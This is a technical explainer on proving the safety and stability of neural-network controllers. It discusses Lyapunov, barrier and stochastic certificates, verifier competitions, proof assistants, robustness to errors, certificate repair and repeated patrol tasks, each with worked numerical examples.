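At least six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition entered LSNC-ReLU. α,β-CROWN came first overall in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026. These rankings cover all benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to certificates.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports that its tool now cuts away the parts of a box that its bounds already rule out, then splits the rest. The team says this more than halves the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

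### Systems made of similar parts

A system of ten vehicles, each with two state variables, has 20 variables, too many for any of these proofs if one certificate has to cover them all. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle or robot its own neural controller, Lyapunov function and barrier function. Each agent interacts with a limited number of neighbours, so a query about one agent involves only a few others.

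An agent's Lyapunov function may rise because of what its neighbours do, as long as the combined effect is still a decrease. Suppose two vehicles satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

Adding the inequalities gives d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(V₁ + V₂), so the sum shrinks exponentially, and both vehicles approach their targets. If each vehicle affected the other three times as strongly, the sum could grow. In general, Zhou and colleagues require the matrix of these coefficients to have non-negative off-diagonal entries and eigenvalues that all have negative real parts. The barrier functions satisfy similar coupled inequalities, which keep the agents from colliding.

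Controllers and certificates verified for a small system can also be reused in a larger one whose parts have the same dynamics and connections. Zhou and colleagues applied this to simulated groups of robots and to platoons of vehicles. The method depends on these repeated parts, so it would not help with a single machine that has 20 tightly coupled variables.

### Gaps between the check and the theorem

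A verifier may prove a statement slightly different from the one the theorem needs. For example, many studies exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check. V is constant at the equilibrium, because the system does not move, and decreases very little nearby. A solver with a numerical tolerance cannot confirm such small decreases.

This exclusion is harmless in a reach-avoid task if the neighbourhood lies inside the goal, where V doesn't have to fall. But it leaves a gap in a proof of convergence, because nothing restricts what happens inside the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues use a tolerance instead. One of their examples checks that

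V(x') − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This proves that V falls whenever it is above 10⁻⁵ and stays below 10⁻⁵ once it gets there. A run in the region covered by the proof therefore gets very close to the equilibrium, but the check does not show that the run converges to it.

Taylor approximations can cause larger errors. Near zero, x − x³/6 is close to sin x, but at x = π it equals about −2.03, while sin x is 0. A proof that uses the approximation applies to the original system only if it also accounts for the largest possible error.

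The code that sets up a query can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in earlier work on the vertical take-off aircraft. The check was supposed to cover a six-dimensional box except for a small cube around the equilibrium, where all six variables are below 0.1 in size. The code instead excluded every state where at least one variable was below 0.1 in size, so it skipped 47 per cent of the box (1 − 0.9⁶) rather than a millionth. After the earlier team corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get that team's training to succeed on this system.

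A proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as a computer runs it if the proof's margin is close to the size of rounding errors. The docking proof requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, from values that can be close to 1. In single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks often use, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the required drop is less than twice that gap. The docking team trained for a drop a thousand times larger, so a verifier might well confirm a larger margin.

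Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding in their bounds, but others do not. The organisers of the verification competition have faced the same problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification without tolerance. The organisers still evaluate the network in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

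In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much such relaxations matter. They ran five existing tools, including Fossil 2.0, on the systems each could handle, 51 in all. Under the tools' own conditions, 19 systems were verified. When they rechecked these 19 certificates under the exact conditions, only 11 passed. Of the other eight, four ended in a δ-sat verdict and four failed a sum-of-squares check, so they remain unproved but may still be valid.

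### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof using a small, carefully written core called the kernel. Proof assistants can handle induction and exact real numbers without a numerical tolerance.

Cao and colleagues built LLM2Cert, which combines one such program, Lean, with a language model and several SMT solvers. The language model proposes a certificate, and a controller if the task needs one. The system first tests the proposal on sampled states. It then sends each condition either to the solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds, or to Lean, where the language model tries to write a proof. Conditions that the solvers leave undecided also go to Lean. Error messages and counterexamples go back to the language model, which can revise the proof or propose another certificate.

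In one example, a controller has to keep a system with two state variables inside the unit circle. Solvers verified three of the four conditions. The fourth, which requires the system to move inwards at the edge of the circle, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The model's first two Lean proofs failed because of technical errors, and the third passed.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, 63 of them from the model's first proposals, without any feedback. Cao and colleagues tested the solvers and Lean separately on the 81 successful certificates. The solvers verified all 41 that involved only polynomials, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean verified 30 of the polynomial certificates and 34 of the others, usually taking several minutes.

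Most of this evidence still depends on the solvers, because LLM2Cert accepted 253 of the 296 conditions for its 81 certificates on a solver's "unsat" verdict, which Lean did not check. The certificates and controllers are also short formulas, whereas the docking, quadrotor and multi-vehicle studies all concern neural controllers. LLM2Cert shows that language models can find and help prove certificates, but it does not extend the range of neural controllers that engineers can verify.

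So does Vancomycert, the study by Sirman and colleagues of a network that doses vancomycin. Their proof assistant, Rocq, handles the parts of the argument that a network verifier cannot. In their model, a dose raises the concentration in the blood to a peak, after which it declines. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition on the network is

c + p·π(c) ≤ C,

where c is the present concentration, π(c) is the dose, p is the peak caused by one unit of the drug, and C is the safe limit. If the limit is 20 and the present concentration is 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak.

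This condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The exponentials in the drug model affect only the constant p, which Sirman and colleagues replace with safe numerical bounds. Rocq then proves the rest by induction over the doses. If the interval between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak, the contributions from earlier doses are falling when the next one arrives. The total therefore never exceeds c + p·π(c), and so never exceeds C.

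The two tools are not fully compatible because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities in its queries. Sirman and colleagues therefore had to prove slightly different properties, including that every dose is strictly positive. But when the concentration is exactly at the limit, any positive dose would push it over. So they require the dose to be below a tiny threshold whenever the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit, and count such doses as zero.

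Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. An error in Marabou, or in the software that passes its result to Rocq, could invalidate the theorem. Sirman and colleagues suggest that the solver produce a detailed proof for Rocq to check, as some SMT solvers already can.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work in a similar way. Engineers first use a proof assistant for systems with continuous motion to prove that a range of actions is safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then checks that the controller always outputs an action in that range. Any network that passes has the same guarantee, so engineers only repeat the second check after retraining a controller. The method has worked on neural controllers for aircraft collision avoidance.

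## What happens to the proof when the model is wrong or the world is noisy?

A certificate proves a statement about the model f and a controller that measures the true state x exactly. The docking proof, for example, assumes that the craft's sensors make no errors, that only gravity and its own thrusters move it, and that its mass is exactly 12 kilograms, although a real craft gets lighter as it burns fuel. The guarantee can therefore fail in practice if f is wrong, a disturbance such as wind pushes the system off course, the controller acts on a faulty measurement, or a new obstacle stands in the way.

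### Requiring a decrease at every nearby state

Suppose the actual next state always lies within a distance δ of the predicted one, f(x, π(x)), for whatever reason. The reach-avoid proof then needs only one change. At every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the decrease condition becomes

V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of f(x, π(x)).

V then falls by at least ε at each actual step, so the rest of the proof works as before.

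An ordinary certificate already tolerates some error. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of V, so that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. If V falls by ε on the predicted step and y is within δ of the predicted state, then

V(y) ≤ V(f(x, π(x))) + Lδ ≤ V(x) − (ε − Lδ).

V therefore still falls as long as δ < ε/L.

For the halving system, x' = x/2 with V = |x|, we had ε = 0.5 and L = 1, so the certificate tolerates any error below 0.5. With δ = 0.4, V falls by at least 0.1 per step, and the bound on the arrival time rises from 8 steps to 40. The limit of 0.5 is exact in this example. Starting from x = 1.2, an error of +0.5 at every step produces 1.1, 1.05, 1.025 and so on, and the run never reaches the goal at |x| ≤ 1.

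Only the ratio of ε to L matters, because multiplying V by 10 multiplies both by 10. The original docking certificates had to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. If such a certificate had L = 1, the formula would guarantee tolerance only to position errors smaller than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

Sensor errors can be handled the same way. Suppose the halving system is x' = x − u, with a controller that outputs u = x/2. A sensor error of e changes the action, and so the next state, by e/2. The certificate therefore tolerates sensor errors below 1. If the controller's output changed more steeply with its input, the certificate would tolerate only smaller errors.

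### Training for a larger tolerance

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to train certificates that tolerate larger errors:

- *Adversarial training* searches around each predicted next state for the point where V is highest, and penalises the networks unless V falls by ε even there. The search may miss the worst point.
- *A Lipschitz margin* adds Lδ to the decrease required at each sampled state.
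- *Lipschitz regularisation* keeps the ordinary decrease condition but penalises the certificate network if its estimated L exceeds a chosen limit.

The experiments used an inverted pendulum and the docking task with its smallest start region, [−1, 1]. After training, Marabou was used to find the largest δ for which the robust conditions hold. This direct check is useful because the ε/L formula does not apply to filtered certificates, which jump to 1.2 at the edge of the unsafe set and so have no finite Lipschitz constant.

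| Training method | Pendulum, main experiment | Pendulum, mean of five trials | Docking, main experiment | Docking, mean of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |
| Lipschitz margin | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.6 times, because the tolerance on the pendulum rose by 4.6 times its starting value, from 0.0015 to 0.0084. But ordinary training did unusually badly in that experiment. Over five trials, the best method roughly doubled the tolerance on both tasks.

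For docking, δ = 0.0172 allows errors of 1.7 centimetres in position and 1.7 centimetres per second in velocity at each one-second step. Full thrust along one axis changes the velocity by 8.3 centimetres per second in that time, so the proof covers thrust errors of about a fifth of full thrust.

The other headline figure, a success rate up to 2.4 times higher, comes from simulated docking in which an adversary chose errors of up to 0.03 at every step. Ordinary controllers succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, and both Lipschitz methods in 100 per cent. An error of 0.03 is larger than any certified δ, so this result is evidence from testing, not a proof. When the errors were random and no larger than 0.05, every method, including ordinary training, succeeded in every run. Adversarial training did not help against adversarial errors larger than those used in training. When the adversary could choose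 errors of up to 0.05, controllers trained this way succeeded in 17 per cent of runs, half the rate of ordinary training.

Lowering the limit on L generally increased the tolerance, but with a limit of 0.8 the docking networks failed to finish training within 12 hours.

### When errors are random

A worst-case requirement can rule out controllers that almost always work. Suppose the halving system also receives a random push of 0.8 at each step, upwards or downwards with equal probability. If every push points away from zero, a run from 4 goes to 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9, and approaches 1.6 without reaching the goal, so no certificate can prove success against every sequence of pushes. But two pushes in a row towards zero bring any run from the initial set to the goal, and with probability 1 this eventually happens. For Gaussian noise, no worst-case bound δ exists, because the noise has no maximum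 size.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore require V to fall only on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is no higher than its present value. To prove that a run reaches the goal safely with probability at least p, where p < 1, their reach-avoid supermartingale V has to meet four conditions:

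- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state x;
- for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 20. To see why this works, imagine a gambler who starts with one pound, never goes into debt, and only plays games that are fair or unfavourable. Let q be the probability that the gambler's fortune ever reaches 20 pounds. If the gambler stops at that point, the expected final fortune is at least 20q. It cannot exceed the initial one pound, so q is at most 1/20. Likewise, V starts at 1 or less and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. A run cannot enter an unsafe state unless V reaches 20, so the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is also at most 5 per cent.

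V falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot become negative, so the run reaches either the goal or the threshold in at most 1/ε steps on average. It reaches the goal first with probability at least 0.95. Proving p = 0.99 requires a threshold of 100, and p = 1 would require an infinite one, so this method cannot prove that success is certain if there are unsafe states.

The success probability that can be proven depends on the shape of V. In the example with random pushes, V = |x|/4 is at most 1 on the initial states, where |x| ≤ 4, and at least 2 on the unsafe states, where |x| ≥ 8. It falls by at least 0.05 on average outside the goal, so the proven probability is 0.5. V = x²/16 also falls on average, but it is at least 4 on the unsafe states, which raises the proven probability to 0.75, still below the true probability of 1.

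Checking the conditions is harder than in the deterministic case because nobody has a formula for the expected output of a neural network. Žikelić and colleagues divide the possible noise values into intervals, bound V on each interval, and weight each bound by the probability of its interval. They do this at every point of a grid over the states, then use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states between grid points.

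In the 2022 experiments, they trained policies and certificates together for three tasks. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3 per cent for a simple system with two variables, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for avoiding two obstacles. For comparison, they trained certificates for arrival alone and calculated the safety probability afterwards. This method gave only 83.4 per cent and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

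Another experiment started from policies with very little prior training. Training a certificate with the policy fixed failed on all three tasks, but training that could also change the policy succeeded on two. These probabilities are for a single trip to the goal, and a controller that repeats the trip runs the risk again each time.

### Other conditions for the same probability

The supermartingale conditions also require that noise never push the system out of the set of states on which V is defined, a requirement Cao and colleagues examine in their comparison of barrier-like methods. No bounded set meets this requirement under Gaussian noise. One remedy is to require V to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the set.

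Another is to use a function h that is a lower bound on the probability of success. It has to be at least p on initial states, at most 1 on the goal and at most 0 on unsafe states. At every safe state x outside the goal, it also has to satisfy

h(x) ≤ λ × (expected value of h at the next state),

where λ is a fixed number below 1, and h must be bounded on the safe states. If we apply this inequality n times, h(x₀) is at most the sum of three contributions. Runs that have reached the goal contribute at most their probability, and runs that have become unsafe contribute nothing positive. Runs that are still going contribute at most λⁿ times the bound on h, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The probability of reaching the goal safely is therefore at least h(x₀), and so at least p.

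Cao and colleagues tested the conditions on a system from Žikelić and colleagues, with p = 0.8. Using networks with two hidden layers of four neurons each, they found a valid h in 22 seconds but no valid supermartingale. With eight neurons per layer, both searches succeeded. Whether a small network is enough can therefore depend on the choice of condition.

Convex optimisation did better than the neural search on two systems with polynomial dynamics. It found polynomial certificates for both in seconds, while the neural search failed under every condition tested, although it was limited to ten rounds.

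### Noise in continuous time

Engineers often describe continuous motion with noise by a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dw,

where w is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and g sets its strength. The expected rate of change of V is then

G[V] = ∇V · f + ½ Σᵢⱼ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The first term is the ordinary derivative of V along the dynamics, and the second accounts for the curvature of V. Noise pushes the state equally in both directions, but where V curves upwards, a push uphill raises V by more than the opposite push lowers it.

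For example, let dx = −x dt + s dw and V = x². Then G[V] = −2x² + s². Close to zero the noise wins and V rises on average, but if the goal is |x| ≤ 1 and s² < 2, V falls on average everywhere outside it. The conditions for a certificate are otherwise the same as before, with G[V] < 0 in place of the expected decrease. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*

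 (2026) concerns conditions of this kind that are necessary as well as sufficient.

V needs second derivatives here, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks, so Kong and colleagues use smooth neurons. A loss of zero amounts to a proof in their method, which reached p = 0.95 on every system it certified. It took 423 seconds on a noisy pendulum, compared with 129 for the closest earlier method. But on a system with three variables, the earlier method ran out of memory after creating 434,000 cells, while theirs needed 7,300 cells and 11 minutes.

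The systems with three or more variables in this comparison were all versions of geometric Brownian motion, a simple model with linear drift and noise that grows with the state. The tilt-rotor aircraft is a more demanding test because its controller must take it from near-hover to forward flight under complex aerodynamics. The controllers that Kong and colleagues trained together with certificates succeeded in every simulated run, so their true success rate is probably well above the proven 95 per cent.

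### When the equations are unknown

All these methods need a model and some knowledge of its errors. If engineers have only measurements, they can fit a model to the data and then look for a certificate that holds for every model consistent with the data.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁, u and x₁x₂, with unknown weights. If the measurements have no errors, enough varied samples determine the weights exactly. Hu and colleagues used 300 samples for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and 50 for an iron ball held up by a magnet. Each system has three state variables and needed six known functions. Hu and colleagues then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function, and checked them with dReal everywhere except in a small spherical region around the target.

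Inside the ball, they approximated the system by a linear one and bounded the error using the curvature of the dynamics. They estimated the maximum curvature from dense samples, so this part is not a complete proof. For the iron ball, the argument would fail if the true maximum were more than about 1.5 times the estimate.

If the measurements contain errors of limited total size, many sets of weights are consistent with the data, and V has to fall for all of them. Suppose the data are consistent with dx/dt = ax + u for any a between 0.3 and 0.7. The controller u = −x then gives dx/dt = (a − 1)x. Since a − 1 is between −0.7 and −0.3, V = x² falls for every possible a. Hu and colleagues derive a single general inequality that covers all consistent models. It accounts for errors in the data used to fit the model, but not for wind or sensor errors while the controller is running. It also requires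 the list of known functions to be complete.

Another approach fits a neural network to the dynamics, without any such list. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that proved stability for a learned model and used Lipschitz bounds to extend the result to the true system. For example, suppose the learned model is within 0.01 of the truth at every sample, and every state is within 0.02 of a sample. If the true and learned dynamics both have a Lipschitz constant of 2, the error can grow by at most (2 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.08 between samples, so the total error is at most 0.09. This bound replaces δ in the robust decrease condition. But no finite set of samples can establish the true system's Lipschitz constant, so engineers have to assume it or derive it from physics. Keeping every state close to a sample also takes far more data as the number of variables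 grows.

Some data-driven methods guarantee safety only for a limited time. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a barrier condition for a horizon of T steps. If the barrier function B is at most η on initial states, is at least γ on unsafe states, and rises by at most c per step, the system stays safe for T steps as long as η + cT < γ. With η = 0, γ = 1 and c = 0.01, the guarantee covers 99 steps. Only c = 0 gives a guarantee for unlimited time. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) applies k-induction in the same setting.

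### When a new obstacle appears

A new obstacle can invalidate a certificate even if the model is perfect, because B may be negative on states that have just become unsafe. Retraining everything may take too long for a robot already at work. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old policy and certificate in most of the state space and changes them only in a box around the obstacle.

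Inside the box, Lv and colleagues look for a local barrier certificate, with the obstacle as the unsafe set and the states where a run can enter the box as the initial set. When a run enters or leaves the box, the proof switches from one certificate to the other, and the new certificate must be at most zero at that point. To check this, they use reachability analysis to enclose the states where runs cross, then bound both certificates there.

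They try the cheapest repair first:

1. Keep the policy and all but the last layer of an existing certificate network. The conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can look for suitable values. The program checks a grid of states, with margins that cover the gaps.
2. If no such weights exist, adjust the policy by gradient descent and solve the linear program again after each change.
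3. If this takes too long, train a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

They added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four benchmarks, and repaired the certificate every time. The table gives the times for the first three obstacles:

| Benchmark | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
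| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

Full retraining did not succeed within its two-hour limit for the second or third obstacle on any of the four benchmarks. Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining, but this average covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, and the individual figures range from 3.5 to 26. Later repairs were mostly faster because they could start from a certificate that already described the surroundings of an obstacle. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first obstacle required new local training, and later repairs failed when they started from the original certificate instead of a repaired one.

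Repair also depends on the size of the box. On these two benchmarks, narrowing the box's margin around the obstacle by 40 per cent from the default left too little room for a repair. With a margin 40 per cent wider than the default, the linear program was no longer enough, and local training took about 7 minutes for the mountain car and 14 for the pendulum.

The main alternative to repair is a safety filter, which can react to an obstacle at once but has to check actions whenever the system runs. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, filtering took 573 seconds of computation, while the three repairs took 96 seconds. A filter may still be the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears. A repair also requires the system to wait somewhere safe, for more than 15 minutes in the slowest case.

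The repaired guarantee assumes exact dynamics and a correct outline of the obstacle, so it does not cover the model and sensor errors discussed above. It also covers only safety, not whether the system reaches a goal. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original ones.

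## Why does the proof break when the task has to be repeated?

A reach-avoid certificate proves that a run arrives safely at its goal. That is enough for a spacecraft that docks once, but a security patrol or a warehouse robot has to keep returning to the same places for as long as it works. Computer scientists call this requirement recurrence and often write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of infinite runs. In this notation, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇A requires that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, which means the run must visit A infinitely often.

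Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and go to the break room at least once. Barrier certificates suit the conference room requirement and ranking functions suit the break room requirement, but visiting the two offices infinitely often requires more than these.

### A patrol on five cells

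Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and it must keep visiting both ends forever.

No deterministic policy that sees only the current cell can do this. The robot must at some point step right from cell 2 to get from cell 0 to cell 4, and step left from cell 2 to get back. But a deterministic policy assigns a single action to cell 2. If that action is "right", a robot that has reached cell 4 never gets back to cell 0, and if it is "left", a robot at cell 0 never reaches cell 4. More training doesn't help, because no choice of weights makes a network give two outputs for the same input.

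The robot needs to remember its direction of travel. The state is then a pair, such as "cell 2, heading right", and one lap takes eight steps through eight different states. *Characterising memory in infinite games* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2022) gives a smaller example, a game in which a player must alternate forever between two moves. A player without memory always makes the same move from the same position and loses. With two memory states, the player can win every winnable game with this objective. Finite memory is also enough for every task that a finite automaton can describe.

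There are two exceptions. If the robot's state includes its velocity, the policy can act differently when the robot is moving right through the middle than when it is moving left, so the velocity serves as memory. A policy that flips a coin to choose its direction at cells 1, 2 and 3 also visits both ends infinitely often with probability 1. But it takes 16 steps on average to get from one end to the other, instead of 4, and no number of steps is certain to be enough.

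### Why no function can fall all the way round

Memory solves the control problem but not the proof problem. Call the eight states of the lap s₀ to s₇. If V fell at every step, we would have

V(s₀) > V(s₁) > … > V(s₇) > V(s₀),

so V(s₀) would have to be smaller than itself. Even a function that merely never rises must have the same value at all eight states. A run that never returns to exactly the same state doesn't escape the problem. If V is bounded below and falls by at least ε at every step, the run must end, and a patrol is not supposed to end.

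A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it when we allow arbitrarily small jumps along the way. Charles Conley proved that a continuous motion on a compact space always has a function that is constant along each chain recurrent run and strictly falls along every other run, as summarised in Liu's *The random case of Conley's theorem* (2007). *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) gives a version for discrete steps, in which two chain recurrent states have the same value exactly when the system can get from each to the other if we allow these jumps. A function like this can therefore show that a robot eventually joins its patrol route, but it cannot show that the robot keeps moving, because the function has the same value everywhere on the route.

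Allowing V to rise at the target solves part of the problem. Suppose the robot only has to keep visiting cell 4, and let V = 4 − cell. The policy "move right, and at cell 4 move left" lowers V by 1 at every step outside cell 4. The step from cell 4 raises V from 0 to 1, and the next step brings the robot back. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) uses this relaxation for tasks with a single set of target states. The reach-avoid conditions already allow the rise, because they require a decrease only outside the goal. If each step from the goal also stays in {V ≤ β}, the same certificate proves that the run keeps returning to the goal forever.

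This proof no longer works with two targets. If we treat cells 0 and 4 as one goal, the policy above still passes, even though the robot only moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4. The proof has to track which end the robot must visit next.

### One certificate per leg

A natural repair is to split the lap into two legs, each with its own controller and reach-avoid certificate. On the right leg, the robot moves right until it reaches cell 4, with V = 4 − cell. On the left leg, it moves left until it reaches cell 0, with V = cell. Each function falls by 1 per step during its leg. At each end, the robot switches controllers and the other function applies.

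The robot has to finish one leg before it starts the next. If it alternated between cells 2 and 3 instead, every step would lower one of the two functions, but the robot would never reach either end. Murali and colleagues discuss the general problem, which is that a mixture of steps can go on forever even if each kind can occur only finitely often in a row.

The legs also have to fit together. Let leg i have the certificate Vᵢ with threshold βᵢ. The handover condition is:

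for every state x in which leg i can end, Vᵢ₊₁(x) ≤ βᵢ₊₁.

Every state in which one leg can end must lie in the region certified for the next leg. The reach-avoid proof guarantees that leg i ends in a goal state with Vᵢ ≤ βᵢ, so checking all such states is enough. The query contains one copy of each certificate and no dynamics, so it is much easier to check than the decrease condition.

Roboticists have used this condition since the 1990s. In *Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek combined controllers for a robot that must keep hitting or balancing a ball on a paddle to stop it from falling to the floor. The combined controller works from every state in which at least one of its parts works. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes one controller as "preparing" another when the first one's goal lies inside the second one's domain. *Funnel Libraries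 for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) applies the condition to motions of limited duration, pictured as funnels, where the outlet of one must fit inside the inlet of the next.

In the five-cell patrol the condition holds trivially, because each leg works from every cell. It can fail if the robot runs on a battery, uses one unit of charge per step and stops when empty. The right leg then succeeds from cell 0, and the left leg from cell 4, if the charge is at least 4, so both legs have valid certificates. But a robot that leaves cell 0 with a charge of 5 arrives at cell 4 with a charge of 1 and cannot return. Real robots can also reach the right place in a state from which the next leg fails, for example by arriving too fast, at the wrong angle or with an arm still extended.

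### A chain has a last stage, but a cycle does not

If the mission has only three legs, we can repair the handovers by working backwards. The last leg must start with a charge of at least 4. The second must end with at least 4, so it must start with at least 8. By the same reasoning, the first must start with at least 12. The docking team built its chain of certificates in this order.

Every leg of a patrol is followed by another, so there is no last stage to start from. If we start with the left leg and work backwards anyway, the required charge rises to 8, 12, 16 and so on without limit. In this case the result is correct, because a robot that never recharges cannot patrol forever.

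Suppose a charger at cell 0 always fills the battery to 10. To show that the robot can repeat the patrol forever, we need a charge h that it is sure to have when it reaches cell 4 and that is enough for the way back. The left leg requires h to be at least 4. The right leg starts with 10 and ends with 6, so h can be at most 6. Any value from 4 to 6 works. If the battery holds only 7, the robot reaches cell 4 with 3, so no value of h works and the patrol is impossible.

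A larger handover region at cell 4 makes the right leg easier to prove, because there are more acceptable states to arrive in, but it makes the left leg harder, because there are more states to start from. In a chain, the next stage's region is already fixed, and the engineer can use all of it. In a cycle, the engineer can guess the handover regions and then treat each leg as a separate reach-avoid task. But if the proof of one leg fails, it may be unclear whether the controller is bad, the guess was wrong or the whole task is impossible.

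### Finding the regions together

For a finite system, a well-known algorithm finds the regions without guessing. It consists of two nested loops:

1. Assume at first that every target state is good, meaning that the task can continue from it forever.
2. Starting from the empty set, collect the states from which the controller can reach a good target state: first those that need one step, then those that need two, and so on.
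3. Discard every target state from which no step leads to a good target state or a collected state.
4. If step 3 discarded anything, go back to step 2 and start collecting again. Otherwise stop.

This procedure computes one fixed point inside another, where a fixed point is a set that a further round leaves unchanged. The inner loop acts as a ranking function, since the round in which it collects a state is the number of steps that state needs to reach a target. The outer loop acts as an invariant, since it keeps only states from which the run can always continue. The two results depend on each other, because the ranking function measures the distance to good target states, and a target state is good only if a ranking function leads from it to another good one.

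In the battery example, the target states are arrivals at whichever end is due next. With no charger and a 20-unit battery, the first round keeps arrivals with a charge of at least 4, the second keeps those with at least 8, and the fifth keeps only those with 20. The sixth round discards all the remaining arrivals. With the charger and a 10-unit battery, the first round keeps every arrival at cell 0 and the arrivals at cell 4 with a charge of at least 4. The second round discards nothing, so the procedure stops.

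With continuous states, the loops may never finish. In *A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Li, Sun and Liu (2021) guarantee that the procedure ends by using boxes of states with a minimum width. They prove that the task is possible from every state the procedure returns. If the boxes are small enough, it also finds every state from which the task would still be possible under a given small disturbance. The nested loops take a lot of computation because the inner loop restarts whenever the outer one discards states. Li, Sun and Liu save time by using nested loops only for the parts of a task that form a cycle, and solving the rest once, in reverse order.

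The method constructs a controller instead of verifying a trained network. In the worst case, the number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which certificates are meant to avoid.

### A network without legs

Using a separate certificate for each leg requires a controller that is divided into legs, and a single network trained on the whole patrol may not be. If it is a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory, those numbers probably encode the direction of travel, but an engineer may not be able to read it from them. The memory is part of the closed loop's state, so the certificate has to depend on it too. A network with 64 memory values adds 64 variables to the proof, while the hardest quadrotor that Shi and colleagues verified had eight variables in total.

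Engineers can avoid this by designing the legs in advance. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) combines trained networks to carry out a larger task. Each network drives the system to one region while avoiding others. One reason for combining networks is that training a single one quickly gets harder as the task becomes more complex. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) takes a similar approach for systems with random disturbances, and notes that verifiers for finished controllers don't show how to combine the parts. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divide a car's route into segments of track, each with its own mode, such as going straight or turning.

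One network can also handle all the legs if it takes the current target as an input and ordinary code changes the target on arrival. While the target is fixed, the network's output again depends only on the present state, and each target can have its own certificate.

### Safety at and after each arrival

A repeated task continues after each arrival at the goal, but the conditions in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* do not restrict the next step.

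The handover condition closes most of this gap. If the left leg's certificate is at most β at the state where the right leg ends, that state is safe, because unsafe states have values of at least α. The left leg's decrease condition also covers the next step. But this assumes that the controller switches on arrival. If the software detects the arrival one step late, the robot takes an extra step under the old controller that neither certificate covers. If the robot waits at the end to unload, the engineer has to prove separately that it stays safe and within the next leg's region during the wait.

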